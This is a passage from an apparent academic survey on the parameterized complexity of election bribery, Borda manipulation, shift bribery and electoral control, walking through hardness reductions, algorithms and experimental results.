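If every swap costs 1, the cost of moving a point from one candidate to another in a vote is the distance between their positions. Dorn and Schlotter therefore treat points as goods flowing through a network and find the cheapest bribery in polynomial time. Allowing a second, slightly higher price makes the problem NP-complete, even for d = 2. It is also W[1]-hard when parameterized by the budget, even if all voters charge the same and no voter has to make more than four swaps. The flow algorithm still finds a bribery that costs at most 1 + ε times the minimum.

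Elkind and colleagues first proved the result for a single voter, and Dorn and Schlotter's proof of W[1]-hardness shows how the difficulty arises. It starts from the problem of finding a clique of size k in a network of N points. The rule is d-approval with d = k + 1, and the voter ranks k + 1 fillers first, then one candidate for each point, then the preferred candidate p.

1. With only one voter, p wins exactly if p is among the top k + 1. Passing a point costs p the large price N², and the budget allows this at most N − k times. At least k points therefore stay above p, and since only k places are available there, exactly k points and no fillers must be above p.
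2. Swapping two points costs 1 if the network links them and nothing otherwise. The price for moving a point past the first filler is N minus the number of its linked points earlier in the ranking. All other swaps are free. A point that passed every earlier point would therefore cost exactly N in total.
3. The k chosen points do not have to pass one another, which saves 1 for each linked pair among them. The budget is (N − k)N² + kN − k(k − 1)/2, so the bribery is affordable only if all k(k − 1)/2 pairs are linked, which means that the chosen points form a clique.

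Swap bribery is hard because its price list has an entry for every pair of candidates and can therefore represent any network. But with five candidates, a single voter has only 120 possible rankings, and the briber can compare them all.

Prices that ignore who the candidates are cannot describe a network in this way, but the problem can still be hard. In August 2026, Koutecký and colleagues proved that swap bribery under d-approval remains NP-complete for every fixed d ≥ 2 when prices depend only on positions in the ranking. Displacing a voter's favourite may then cost more than reordering the bottom of the ranking. With these prices, the problem becomes solvable in polynomial time if the briber can win over any fraction of a group of voters, as is nearly true in a very large electorate. Allowing fractions helps less with general prices. Under d-approval, the problem then has an algorithm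 with running time m^O(d) times a polynomial, but no FPT algorithm parameterized by d unless FPT = W[1]. Under Borda, it stays NP-hard even if the briber can influence only one type of voter.

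## Borda manipulation: few manipulators, few candidates, weighted votes

In coalitional manipulation, k voters know how everybody else will vote and look for rankings that together make their candidate p win. This resembles a bribery problem in which those k voters change their rankings for free and nobody else can be bribed. Most papers, and the examples below, count a tie for first place as a win for p. Under the Borda rule, a single manipulator can find the right ranking quickly, but for two manipulators the problem is NP-complete.

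### One manipulator

Suppose five voters have ranked the candidates a, b, c, d and p. One ranks a > b > c > p > d, and the other four form two pairs with opposite rankings, which together give every candidate 8 points. The scores are 12 for a, 11 for b, 10 for c, 9 for p and 8 for d. A sixth voter with the sincere ranking p > a > b > c > d would raise p to 13 points but a to 15.

*Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, describes a greedy method for this situation that Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick gave in 1989. The manipulator puts p first, which brings p to 13 points, and then fills the other places from the top, each time with any remaining candidate who would not overtake p there. Second place is worth 3 points, which would take a to 15, b to 14 and c to 13, so c can go there. Third place is worth 2 points and can go to b, and fourth place is worth 1 point and can go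 to a. The result is p > c > b > a > d, with p, a, b and c tied on 13. If the manipulator had put d second, the method could have produced p > d > c > b > a, and p would have won outright.

If some ranking makes p win, the method finds one, whichever candidate it chooses when several could take the next place. Let R be a ranking that makes p win, and suppose the method still has r candidates to place. One of them, x, is above the other r − 1 in R, so x gets at least as many points in R as the next free place is worth. Since x does not overtake p in R, and p now has at least as many points as in R, x can take that place, and the method does not get stuck.

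The argument works for any voting rule in which a candidate's score depends only on which candidates are below them in each vote, and does not fall when more candidates are below them. Copeland's rule and maximin also have this property, but the single transferable vote (STV) does not. STV repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those votes on to the voters' next choices, so the order of the lower places matters in later rounds. Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that manipulating STV is NP-hard even for one voter.

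### Two manipulators

If all manipulators put p first, p's final score is fixed. A rival's gap is the number of points the manipulators can give that rival without letting it overtake p. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which two voters have given 3 points to a, 4 to b, 5 to c and none to p. Two manipulators can raise p to 6, which leaves gaps of 3, 2 and 1. Each manipulator must also give the rivals 2, 1 and 0 points in some order. These points total 6, the same as the gaps, so every gap must be filled.

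Suppose the first manipulator gives the most points to the weakest rival and votes p > a > b > c. All three rivals then have 5 points, and the second manipulator must raise one of them to 7. The rankings p > b > a > c and p > a > c > b work because they give a 1 + 2 points, b 2 + 0 and c 0 + 1, which leaves each rival with 6. So the manipulators have to plan their rankings together.

Davies and colleagues proved in 2011 that this planning is NP-complete for two manipulators, which settled a well-known open question. Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger independently proved the same result that year in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard*. Both proofs start from Permutation Sum, a problem that Wenci Yu, Han Hoogeveen and Jan Karel Lenstra had shown to be NP-complete in work on scheduling. Its input is a list of q whole numbers that add up to q(q + 1). The task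 is to fill each of two rows with the numbers 1 to q, in any order, so that each column adds up to the number in the same position on the list. For the list 3, 4, 5, the rows 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 3 are a solution.

The reduction by Davies and colleagues builds an election with q + 3 candidates: p, a blocker, a dummy and one candidate for each of the q numbers on the list.

1. The candidate for each number has a gap equal to that number. The blocker has gap 0, and the dummy's gap is so large that it never matters.
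2. Both manipulators must put p first and the blocker last, which leaves the scores 1 to q + 1 for the other candidates.
3. The gaps of the number candidates total q(q + 1), which is also the total of two copies of 1 to q. If one of these candidates received a score of q + 1, the total would be too large. So the dummy takes second place in both votes.
4. The number candidates then receive the scores 1 to q once from each manipulator, and every gap must be filled exactly. The two votes are the two rows of a solution to Permutation Sum.

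To give candidates a, b and c totals of 3, 4 and 5 points respectively, the two manipulators can vote p > dummy > b > c > a > blocker and p > dummy > c > a > b > blocker.

The proof still needs honest votes that produce these gaps. Davies and colleagues build them from pairs of votes. The first vote in each pair ranks x first, the dummy second and the others after them in some order. The second ranks those others first, in reverse order, followed by x and then the dummy. Each pair raises x by one point relative to the others and lowers the dummy by one. In the example, 28 such pairs are enough.

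### What this means for the number of voters

Betzler and colleagues needed only three honest votes, but many more dummy candidates. Borda manipulation is therefore NP-complete with five voters in total, and para-NP-hard for the number of manipulators, k, and the number of voters, n. *The Geometry of Coalition Power* (2026), a study of coalitions in committee elections, lists the problem as W[1]-hard for the size of the coalition. The 2011 result is stronger because it also rules out an XP algorithm unless P = NP.

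The proofs do not automatically extend to larger coalitions. Betzler and colleagues extended them to each fixed coalition size k ≥ 3, but only by assuming a conjecture about writing numbers in k rows. Yu was convinced in 1996 of having a proof of the conjecture but died in 2002, and it was still open in 2011.

Five voters is also the smallest number for which the problem can be hard. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (Shen, Tang and Deng, 2020) shows that two manipulators can always defeat two other voters. Each manipulator reverses one of the other two votes and then moves p to the top. Before p moves, every candidate has m − 1 points from each pair of opposite votes, or 2(m − 1) in total. Moving p up cannot raise a rival's score, so no rival ends with more than the 2(m − 1) points that p receives from the manipulators alone. The same argument works whenever there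 are at least as many manipulators as other voters. With four voters, a single manipulator can therefore use the greedy method, and two or more manipulators always succeed.

Shen and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-hard if one of the two other votes counts w times, for any fixed w > 1. They conjecture that, with several voters on each side, manipulation is hard exactly when the manipulators have less total weight than the other voters.

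The hardness also depends on the rule having many different scores. Under d-approval, where each vote gives only ones and zeros, a greedy algorithm finds the best votes for a coalition of any size. Manipulation can be hard again when an election has several winners, because the manipulators may value the possible winners differently. *On Coalitional Manipulation for Multiwinner Elections* (Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and Niedermeier, 2019) shows that, for approval-type rules, maximizing the coalition's total benefit takes polynomial time. Maximizing the benefit of its worst-off member is NP-hard, but fixed-parameter tractable for the combined parameter of the number of manipulators and the number of different values they assign to candidates.

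### Looking inside the hardness proof

Following Niedermeier's advice to deconstruct intractability, Betzler and colleagues then searched their own proof for further parameters. With two manipulators, any j rivals receive at least 0 + 1 + … + (j − 1) points from each manipulator, even if they occupy the last j places. So p can win only if the j smallest gaps total at least j(j − 1) for every j. This condition is not sufficient in general, but p can always win if these totals are at least 1.5 · j(j − 1), so only elections between the two bounds can be hard.

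If the j smallest gaps add up to exactly j(j − 1), the rivals with those gaps have to fill the last j places in both votes. Each such j therefore splits the election into two parts that an algorithm can solve separately. The problem is in FPT when parameterized by the size of the largest part. In the hardness proof, one part contains very many candidates and its gaps leave no slack. Betzler and colleagues consider this unlikely in real elections. They left open whether the problem is also in FPT when parameterized by the number of rivals with small gaps, roughly those who could overtake p if the manipulators ranked the rivals in opposite orders.

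### Few candidates

Conitzer and Walsh point out that if all votes count equally and the winner is easy to compute, manipulation takes polynomial time for any fixed number of candidates. As with swap bribery, an algorithm can list every collection of votes that the coalition might cast. The previous section's technique, an integer program with one variable per ranking, puts the problem in FPT when parameterized by the number of candidates m.

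For Borda, a theorem by Davies and colleagues allows a much smaller program. The coalition has k copies of each score to hand out and only needs to decide which k scores each candidate receives, even if one candidate gets the same score several times. These scores can always be rearranged into k proper rankings because of a classic result on matchings. If every candidate holds k scores and every score occurs k times, one can pick a different score from each candidate. These picks form the first ranking, and repeating the step gives the others.

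The program therefore needs one variable for each pair of a rival and a score, or (m − 1)² variables. With ten candidates, that is 81 variables instead of 362,880. Betzler and colleagues asked whether an algorithm for two manipulators could take fewer than about m! steps, and the theorem gives a simple way to do this. The algorithm goes through the rivals one at a time and tracks how many copies of each score it has used. Each score has two copies, so there are at most 3^(m−1) combinations of counts to track, or about 1.2 × 10^9 for 20 candidates, compared with 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10^18.

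Manipulation of STV is also easier to compute when there are few candidates. Conitzer and Walsh report an algorithm for one manipulator that takes about n · 1.62^m steps. For 20 candidates, the exponential factor is only about 15,500.

### Weighted votes

Some votes count more than others in a shareholders' meeting, or in a council whose members represent districts of different sizes. Manipulators with different weights are not interchangeable, so deciding how many of them cast each ranking is not enough. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang focused mainly on weighted votes in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?* because they had shown that simpler forms of manipulation cannot be hard with few candidates.

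Borda manipulation with weighted votes is hard even with three candidates. Suppose four manipulators have weights 3, 5, 6 and 8, and two other voters, each with weight 11, rank b > c > p and c > b > p. The two other voters give b and c 33 points each and p none. The manipulators put p first, which gives p 2 × 22 = 44 points, so b and c can each gain at most 11 points without beating p. The manipulators' second places are worth 22 points in total, so exactly half must go to b and half to c. This is possible here because 3 + 8 = 5 + 6. In general, the manipulators must split their weights into two groups with equal sums, which is the NP-complete problem Partition.

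Both sides in the example have a total weight of 22, yet finding a manipulation in elections of this form is NP-hard. The conjecture of Shen and colleagues therefore cannot hold if the weights are part of the input, though it may hold for fixed weights.

Conitzer and Walsh list the number of candidates at which the weighted problem becomes NP-complete under different rules. Many of these thresholds come from the study by Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang:

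| Weighted coalitional manipulation is NP-complete from | Voting rules |
|---|---|
| three candidates | Borda, veto, Bucklin, STV, plurality with a runoff |
| four candidates | Copeland, maximin |
| five candidates | ranked pairs |
| no number of candidates (always polynomial) | plurality, Schulze |

Veto is (m − 1)-approval, in which every candidate except a voter's last gets a point. The entry for Copeland assumes that a drawn contest is worth half a point. Every rule that gives fixed points for positions is hard with three or more candidates, unless it is equivalent to plurality.

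Hemaspaandra and colleagues established the threshold for ranked pairs and also give a polynomial-time algorithm for up to four candidates. For more candidates, they show that the problem is in FPT when the parameter combines the number of candidates with the number of different weights in the coalition. Manipulators with equal weights are again interchangeable, so an integer program can count them in groups. With few candidates, the problem is therefore tractable in principle even for a coalition of a thousand people with three different weights.

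Two further facts limit the protection that weights offer. First, Partition is hard only when the numbers are very large. As Conitzer and Walsh note for veto, a standard algorithm that tracks all achievable sums is fast if the weights are small, as party seat counts in a parliament are. Second, preventing a candidate from winning is often easy even when making one win is hard. Under Borda, for example, the manipulators can all cast the same vote, with a rival first and the unwanted candidate last, so the coalition only has to try each rival in turn.

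### Shrinking the election

Manipulation with equal votes also allows data reduction. *Kernelization Complexity of Possible Winner and Coalitional Manipulation Problems in Voting* (Dey, Misra and Narahari, 2015) gives a kernel for Borda whose size is polynomial in m, provided the number of manipulators is at most polynomial in m. The honest votes matter only through the gaps. If any gap is negative, manipulation fails. A gap above k(m − 1) can be lowered to k(m − 1), because no rival can receive more than that from k manipulators. A small set of new votes can then produce the same gaps. With five candidates and two manipulators, every gap then lies between 0 and 8, and fewer than a hundred votes can replace the votes of a million people. The paper also gives similar kernels for Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs.

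Deciding whether a candidate could still win given incomplete ballots, as discussed in the previous section, is called the possible-winner problem. Coalitional manipulation is the special case in which each ranking is either complete or blank. Both problems are NP-complete under Borda and in FPT for m, but Dey and colleagues proved that the possible-winner problem has no kernel of size polynomial in m unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The same holds under Copeland, maximin, Bucklin and ranked pairs. This answered a question from the 2014 list of research challenges.

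The proof starts from the problem of covering elements with a limited number of given sets. Each element becomes a candidate, and each set becomes a partial vote in which one special candidate, w, may jump over the candidates for that set's elements. Each jump lowers those candidates' scores by a few points. For the preferred candidate to win, every element candidate has to lose points, and w can make only as many jumps as the cover may have sets. So the jumps must correspond to a cover. The number of candidates grows only with the number of elements, but there may be exponentially many different sets and hence as many different partial votes. A manipulator's blank vote contains no such information, which is why the gaps can summarize the whole election.

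### How well simple methods work

In practice, a coalition would be satisfied with a method that usually works, perhaps with an extra member or two. Michael Zuckerman, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed one called Reverse. It builds the votes one at a time, ranking p first and the rivals in reverse order of their current scores, until p wins. They proved that Reverse needs at most one manipulator more than the minimum. So NP-hardness protects a Borda election only when the coalition is exactly one member short of what Reverse requires.

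Davies and colleagues designed two further methods that distribute scores without building the votes one at a time. Largest Fit gives the largest remaining score to the rival with the largest remaining gap. Average Fit divides each rival's gap by the number of scores they have yet to receive, then gives the rival with the highest average the largest score that fits.

They tested the methods on elections with 4 to 128 candidates and 4 to 128 honest voters, with 1,000 elections of each size. In half of the tests, all rankings were equally likely. In the other half, the votes came from an urn model: after each draw, the ranking goes back into the urn with m! copies of itself, so the second vote equals the first about half the time. A constraint solver found the true minimum within an hour for 64,031 of the 64,209 distinct elections. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2014), in *Complexity of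 and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson’s and Baldwin’s*, report how often each method reached that minimum:

| Method | Random votes, 4 candidates | Random votes, 128 candidates | Urn votes, 4 candidates | Urn votes, 128 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 94.2% | 65.3% | 93.3% | 64.5% |
| Largest Fit | 92.9% | 79.9% | 66.3% | 30.6% |
| Average Fit | 100% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.9% |

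Across all sizes, Average Fit found the minimum number of manipulators in 98.7% of elections with random votes and 99.7% of those with urn votes. It never did worse than Reverse, though nobody has proved that it cannot. Largest Fit does badly when voters agree. If 720 voters all rank a > b > c > p, then 720 manipulators can make p win by voting p > c > b > a, but Largest Fit needs at least 37 more.

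These elections are artificial, and the manipulators know every other vote. The coalitions were also large relative to the electorate. With urn votes, the minimum coalition size averaged between 33 and 42 manipulators for elections with at most 128 other voters. Recruiting that many people might be difficult, even though computing their votes was easy. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) studies the separate question of whether a large enough group of dissatisfied voters exists in large electorates.

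Davies and colleagues ran the same methods on two rules that apply Borda scores in rounds. Baldwin's rule eliminates the candidate with the lowest score in each round, and Nanson's rule eliminates everyone below the average. Manipulating either rule is NP-hard even for a single voter. With five candidates and five honest voters, Average Fit found the minimum number of manipulators in only 76 to 80% of elections under these rules, compared with more than 99% under Borda. Reverse also loses its guarantee and can need any number of extra manipulators. Davies and colleagues conclude that the two rules are harder to manipulate in practice. However, for elections this small, the experiments show only that the quick methods do worse, because trying all possibilities still found the true minimum.

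## Shift bribery: how prices and the size of the campaign change the answer

Manipulators choose their own votes, but a campaign has to persuade other people, and it usually speaks for only one candidate. Elkind and colleagues modelled this in 2009 as shift bribery, the special case of swap bribery in which every swap must involve the preferred candidate p, arguing that spending money on behalf of another candidate may look unethical. The campaign can only move p up in the rankings, and each voter has a price for each number of places. Leaving a vote alone costs nothing, and moving p further never costs less. The problem is to decide whether p can win within a budget B, where a tie for first place again counts as a win.

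The prices can represent something other than bribes. *Approximation and Hardness of Shift-Bribery* (Faliszewski, Manurangsi and Sornat, 2019) treats each race of a Formula One season as a vote on the drivers. If the price of moving a driver up is how much faster they would have had to finish, the cheapest bribery is the smallest total speed-up that would have made them champion. *Bribery as a Measure of Candidate Success* (2021) proposes bribery costs as a general measure of how well each candidate did. *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020) instead counts the briberies that would change the result, and finds that scores alone are a poor guide to a candidate's strength.

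Shift bribery can be solved in polynomial time under d-approval, because the only useful move in any vote is to lift the preferred candidate p into place d. Elkind and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete under Borda, maximin and Copeland.

### Five kinds of prices

The NP-hardness proofs all used voters who charge the same fee however far p moves. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Prices Matter for the Parameterized Complexity of Shift Bribery*, therefore examined whether the difficulty comes from the prices. They distinguish five families:

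| Prices | Definition | Example: price for one place, for two places |
|---|---|---|
| unit | every place costs 1 | 1, 2 |
| convex | each further place costs at least as much as the one before | 1, 3 |
| all-or-nothing | each voter charges a flat fee for any distance | 1, 1 |
| sortable | voters with the same ranking have one order from cheapest to dearest that holds for every distance | 1, 3 for one voter and 2, 4 for another |
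| arbitrary | the price never falls with distance | 1, 5 for one voter and 2, 4 for another |

Unit prices are both convex and sortable, and all-or-nothing prices are sortable. The last example in the table is convex but not sortable, because moving the preferred candidate up one place costs less with the first voter, while moving the candidate up two places costs less with the second.

In the thirteen-voter election of the first section, b wins under Borda with 15 points against 12 each for a and c. Suppose the campaign wants a to win. Each place that a moves up adds one point to a's score and takes one from the candidate a passes, so one move leaves a with 13 points and b with at least 14. Two moves are enough. The campaign can move a up one place in both c > b > a votes, which leaves a with 14 points and b with 13, or to the top of just one of them, which leaves a and b tied on 14.

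With unit prices, moving the candidate up one place in two votes costs 2, as does moving the candidate up two places in one vote. If every voter charges 1 for the first shift and 2 more for the second, bribing two voters is cheaper, at 2 instead of 3. If every voter charges a flat fee of 1, bribing one voter is cheaper, at 1 instead of 2.

### Three measures of a campaign and two of an election

Bredereck and colleagues studied five parameters. The table includes later results that completed theirs.

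| Parameter | Where it may be small | Borda and maximin | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| t, total number of places p moves up | nearly tied elections | FPT | W[1]-hard |
| number of voters who change their vote | close races that a few conversations can decide | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard |
| B, budget | poorly funded campaigns | FPT for unit and convex prices, W[2]-hard for the other families | W[1]-hard for unit and convex prices, W[2]-hard for the other families |
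| n, number of voters | search engines, races in a season | FPT for all-or-nothing prices, W[1]-hard for the other families | the same |
| m, number of candidates | presidential elections | FPT | FPT |

Where an entry does not mention prices, it holds for all five families.

### Few shifts under Borda and maximin

Suppose p has 100 points under Borda and the campaign moves p up three places in total. Then p ends with 103 points, whichever votes are changed. Rivals with at most 103 points cannot beat p. Every rival with more than 103 must lose at least one point, and each move takes a point from only one rival, so the campaign fails if there are four or more of them. In general, a campaign that moves p up t places can succeed only if at most t rivals start with more points than p will end with, and the algorithm can identify these rivals from the scores.

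The algorithm can also ignore most voters. When p moves up j places in a vote, the effect depends on which dangerous rivals p passes. For each set of dangerous rivals and each distance j, the algorithm needs to consider only the t cheapest voters who offer that combination, because a campaign with t moves can always replace a more expensive voter with one of them. This leaves at most 2^t · (t + 1) · t voters, and the algorithm tries all ways of distributing the moves among them. For t = 3, there are at most 96 voters and about 885,000 selections.

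Under maximin, p's score is its lowest support in any head-to-head contest. After the algorithm guesses p's final score, p must overtake every rival against whom its support is below that score and every rival whose own score is above it. Each of these rivals requires at least one move, so there are again at most t of them.

For t = 10, the bound on the number of selections is about 3 × 10^50. Faliszewski and colleagues found a much faster algorithm for Borda. It goes through the voters one at a time and records how many points each dangerous rival has lost so far. The points these rivals must lose add up to at most t, so there are at most 2^t combinations to record, or 1,024 for t = 10.

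However, t is small only if the election is very close. Each move reduces p's deficit against any rival by at most two points, so a candidate who trails by 1,000 points needs at least 500 moves. That would be an extremely narrow defeat among a million voters, but 2^t would be at least 2^500, or about 3 × 10^150.

The same reasoning gives a partial kernel in which the number of candidates is at most proportional to t^4 · 2^t and the number of voters is at most proportional to t^3 · 2^t. It is only partial because the prices can still be arbitrarily large. Bredereck and colleagues left open whether polynomial bounds are possible.

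### Why the argument fails for Copeland

Copeland's rule counts only who wins each head-to-head contest, so overtaking a rival in one vote may change nothing. More importantly, p may need a few more wins, no matter against which rivals, in which case there is no short list of dangerous rivals.

With all-or-nothing prices, the hardness proof uses this freedom to encode the search for a clique of size k in a network.

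1. Each point of the network becomes a candidate. Each link becomes a voter who ranks the link's two ends first and p third, and who charges 1 for moving p up. Every other voter charges more than the budget, which is k(k − 1)/2.
2. The remaining votes are chosen so that each point candidate beats p by 2k − 3 votes. The leader has k more wins than p, and no affordable campaign can lower the leader's score. So p has to beat k of the point candidates.
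3. Overtaking a candidate in one vote changes the margin by two. To turn a defeat by 2k − 3 votes into a victory, p must overtake that candidate in k − 1 votes.
4. The budget pays for k(k − 1)/2 voters, and p overtakes two point candidates in each of their votes. That is just enough to overtake k candidates k − 1 times each, and only if the chosen links all run between the same k points.

For k = 3, the campaign can afford three voters and p must overtake each of three candidates twice, so the three links must form a triangle. The total number of places, t = k(k − 1), depends only on k, so the problem is W[1]-hard for t.

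With unit prices, no voter can charge a prohibitive fee. Bredereck and colleagues therefore place at least B filler candidates, where B is the budget, directly above p in the votes that the campaign should leave alone. Since p already beats the fillers, moving p past them uses up the whole budget and gains nothing.

### Few voters to persuade

A campaign that affects only two voters may still have to move p a long way in their rankings, so the number of affected voters is a much less helpful parameter than t. Shift bribery is W[2]-hard for this parameter under all three rules.

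The proofs start from Set Cover, the problem of covering a collection of elements with k of the given sets. In a small example, the elements are 1 to 4, the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, and k = 2. Each element becomes a candidate, and each set becomes a voter who ranks a strong rival d first, then the set's elements, then enough filler candidates to put five candidates above p. Further votes put each element candidate 11 points ahead of p under Borda and d 12 points ahead. With unit prices, the budget is 10.

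Moving p to the top for {1, 2} and {3, 4} gives p ten points. Each element candidate loses one point and d loses two, so all of them tie with p. If the campaign picks {1, 2} and {2, 3} instead, candidate 4 loses nothing and stays one point ahead. The construction includes the rival d so that the campaign must move p to the top of both votes, since otherwise d would not lose two points. The campaign therefore has the same problem as the lobby, which is to find voters who complement one another.

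The proofs for maximin and Copeland use similar voters. Under maximin, p needs one more vote against each element candidate. Under Copeland, each element candidate beats p by one vote. In both cases, p must overtake every element candidate in at least one vote.

Whether a small budget B makes the problem tractable depends on the prices. With a flat fee of 1 per affected voter, the campaign in the example costs 2 instead of 10. In general, a campaign that affects k voters then needs a budget of k, however far it moves the candidate. Limiting the budget is therefore the same as limiting the number of affected voters, and the problem is W[2]-hard for B. With convex prices, the campaign can make all the free moves first, and each further place costs at least 1. The budget then limits the number of remaining moves, so the problem is in FPT for Borda and maximin.

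### Few voters in the whole election

When the number of votes n is small, an algorithm can try every combination of final positions for the preferred candidate p. With m candidates, this takes about m^n attempts, so the problem is in XP for the parameter n. With all-or-nothing prices, every shift within a vote costs the same, so the campaign can move p to the top of each vote it pays for. The algorithm then only has to try the 2^n possible sets of votes to pay for.

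But shift bribery is W[1]-hard for all three rules when parameterized by n, even with unit prices. Bredereck and colleagues proved this for Copeland, and *Complexity of Shift Bribery in Committee Elections* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2016) proved it for Borda with a method that also works for maximin.

The Borda proof starts from the problem of choosing one point of each colour, with no two linked, in a network whose points have h colours. Points and links become candidates, and p must overtake each of them at least once. Each colour has two main voters. The first ranks the points of that colour above p, each followed by its links and some fillers, and the second ranks the same list in reverse. The budget allows p to climb part of the way up both lists. Together the two climbs can pass every point of the colour, but they must miss the links of one point, where they meet.

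This chooses one point per colour. A link candidate appears in the lists for both of its ends, so p misses it only if both ends were chosen. The campaign therefore succeeds exactly when no two chosen points are linked. The construction needs only 4h + 2 voters, but their rankings are very long. With few voters, the hard part is deciding how far to move p in each vote.

### Approximation in FPT time

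An FPT approximation scheme avoids this difficulty by allowing a slightly higher cost. For every ε > 0, it finds a campaign that makes p win and costs at most 1 + ε times the minimum, and its running time is FPT for the parameter and ε together.

Bredereck and colleagues give such a scheme for few voters, which works for all five price families. The algorithm tries every possible value of P, the largest amount that the cheapest campaign pays to any one voter. There are at most n · m such values. For each value, it rounds every price up to a multiple of εP/n, which leaves about n/ε price levels per voter, and tries every combination of levels. In each vote it moves p as far as the chosen level allows. Rounding adds at most εP/n per voter, or εP in total. Since the cheapest campaign costs at least P, the result is within the promised factor.

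With five voters and ε = 0.1, there are 51 levels per voter and about 345 million combinations for each guess, regardless of the number of candidates. For a season of twenty races, there are about 10^46 combinations, so the scheme is practical only for very small electorates.

They also give an approximation scheme for few candidates with sortable prices. It groups voters with the same ranking and approaches the cheapest in each group first, so a campaign can be described by a list of amounts to spend, one for each further place p moves within each group. If there are M amounts, at least one is at least 1/M of the budget. The algorithm guesses which one, assigns it that share and repeats until only a fraction ε/M of the budget is left. It then adds this remainder to every amount, which raises the total by at most a factor of 1 + ε. Because the minimum cost is unknown, the algorithm tries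 a series of budgets, each 1 + ε times the previous one, so the final cost is at most (1 + ε)² times the minimum. Even with three candidates and ε = 0.1, the search has about 10^66 branches.

For few candidates, exact algorithms have since replaced this scheme. Bredereck and colleagues could prove only that shift bribery with convex or arbitrary prices is in XP for the number of candidates, m. Knop and colleagues later used n-fold integer programming to show that the problem is in FPT for m under all three rules, whatever the prices.

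### Approximation without a small parameter

Shift bribery under Borda is easy to approximate even in large elections. Elkind and colleagues observed that if some k moves make p win, then any 2k moves do, because k moves improve p's score relative to any rival by at most 2k points and each move gives p at least one point. They used this to derive a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a winning campaign costing at most twice the minimum.

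Faliszewski and colleagues replaced the factor of two with 1 + ε for every fixed ε > 0. With unit prices, if the cheapest campaign has k moves, p gains k points and the rivals lose k in total. A rival who starts more than (1 + ε)k points ahead of p must therefore lose more than εk points, so there are fewer than 1/ε such rivals. The algorithm handles these rivals exactly, then makes up to εk further moves anywhere to bring p level with everybody else. For ε = 0.1, it has to handle fewer than ten rivals exactly. For other prices, where a few extra points can be very expensive, the algorithm uses linear programming. Since neither version requires the number of voters or candidates to be small, FPT approximation schemes are now more useful for maximin and Copeland than for Borda.

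Shift bribery is hard to approximate under Copeland's rule. Faliszewski and colleagues show that a good approximation would lead to one for finding the k points of a network with the most links among them, a problem most researchers believe to be very hard. They also rule out FPT approximation schemes when the parameter is the number of moves or the number of affected voters, but only by assuming Gap-ETH, a stronger form of the exponential time hypothesis (see the first section).

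When the parameter is the number of moves t and prices are unit, W[1]-hardness rules out an FPT approximation scheme unless FPT = W[1]. The cheapest campaign costs at most t, so a campaign that costs at most 1 + 1/(2t) times as much is at most half a unit more expensive. Costs are whole numbers, so that campaign must be optimal, and the scheme would solve the problem exactly. This argument does not extend to the number of affected voters, because bribing even two voters can cost any amount.

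### Committees and parliaments

Bredereck and colleagues' 2016 proof for Borda is part of a study of elections that fill several seats, in which p only has to belong to some winning committee. Shift bribery takes polynomial time if the seats go to the candidates with the most first places, or if each voter gives one point each to as many candidates as there are seats. But if the seats go to the candidates with the highest Borda scores, the problem is W[1]-hard for t, even with unit prices.

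The reason is the same as for Copeland. When there are several seats, p no longer has to catch every rival who is ahead, so the campaign can choose whom to catch. The proof again turns the vertices of a graph into candidates and its edges into voters. With N vertices and N − k + 1 seats, p has to catch k of the vertex candidates, and each of them must lose k − 1 points. The budget covers only k(k − 1)/2 edge voters, so the k corresponding vertices must form a clique.

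Chamberlin–Courant rules aim to give every voter at least one committee member they like, so a voter's contribution to a committee's score depends only on the member they rank highest. Finding the best committee is NP-hard, so shift bribery is hard even when p doesn't move. Winners are easy to compute under greedy versions, which add one member at a time, but shift bribery remains W[2]-hard for t. Unless FPT = W[2], no FPT algorithm for t can even guarantee a cost within a constant factor of the minimum. In the proof for approval scores, moving p up one place takes one approval from a candidate who would have been chosen early. A nearly identical candidate is chosen instead, which changes who is chosen in later rounds. With unit prices, the problem is still in FPT for m, the number of candidates, under all these committee rules.

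Shift bribery can be easier in parliamentary elections. *Bribery for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections* (2025) reports that shift bribery for a single party under Borda scoring takes polynomial time if there is no minimum share of support for entering parliament, and is NP-hard if there is one. This is probably because the total number of Borda points is fixed, so a party's share depends only on how many places it moves up. With a threshold, the result also depends on which rivals fall below it.

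### Voters who do not do as they are told

The basic model assumes that every voter the campaign pays moves p exactly as agreed and influences nobody else. *How Hard is Safe Bribery?* (2022) drops the first assumption. A bribery is safe if the briber never ends up with a worse winner than before, even when voters only partly do as agreed. A bribery can be unsafe because a partial move may take enough points from one rival to let another, whom the briber likes less, win.

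For Borda, maximin and Copeland, checking whether a given plan is safe is FPT when the parameter is the number of moves. A plan with t moves can be carried out, fully or partially, in at most 2^t ways, so an algorithm can check them all. Finding a safe plan is only known to be in XP for this parameter. Under Borda, checking safety is co-W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of bribed voters, meaning that detecting an unsafe plan is W[1]-hard.

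*Shift Bribery over Social Networks* drops the second assumption and lets voters influence their contacts. This makes the problem W[2]-hard when parameterized by the budget, and also when parameterized by the largest number of contacts any voter has. If the network has bounded treewidth, so that it resembles a tree, an exact algorithm can solve the problem by working through the network piece by piece.

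## Electoral control: adding and deleting candidates or voters

In electoral control, an organizer called the chair changes who stands or who votes, but voters still vote sincerely. Control is constructive if the chair wants a particular candidate to win, and destructive if the chair wants to keep a particular candidate from winning.

In the thirteen-voter election from the first section, a wins under plurality with 5 first places against 4 each for b and c. If the chair removes b from the ballot, the four b > c > a voters vote for c, who beats a by 8 to 5. Removing a makes b beat c by 9 to 4, and removing c makes a beat b by 7 to 6. Because the majorities form a cycle, the chair can make any of the three candidates win by choosing whom to remove.

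### The standard forms

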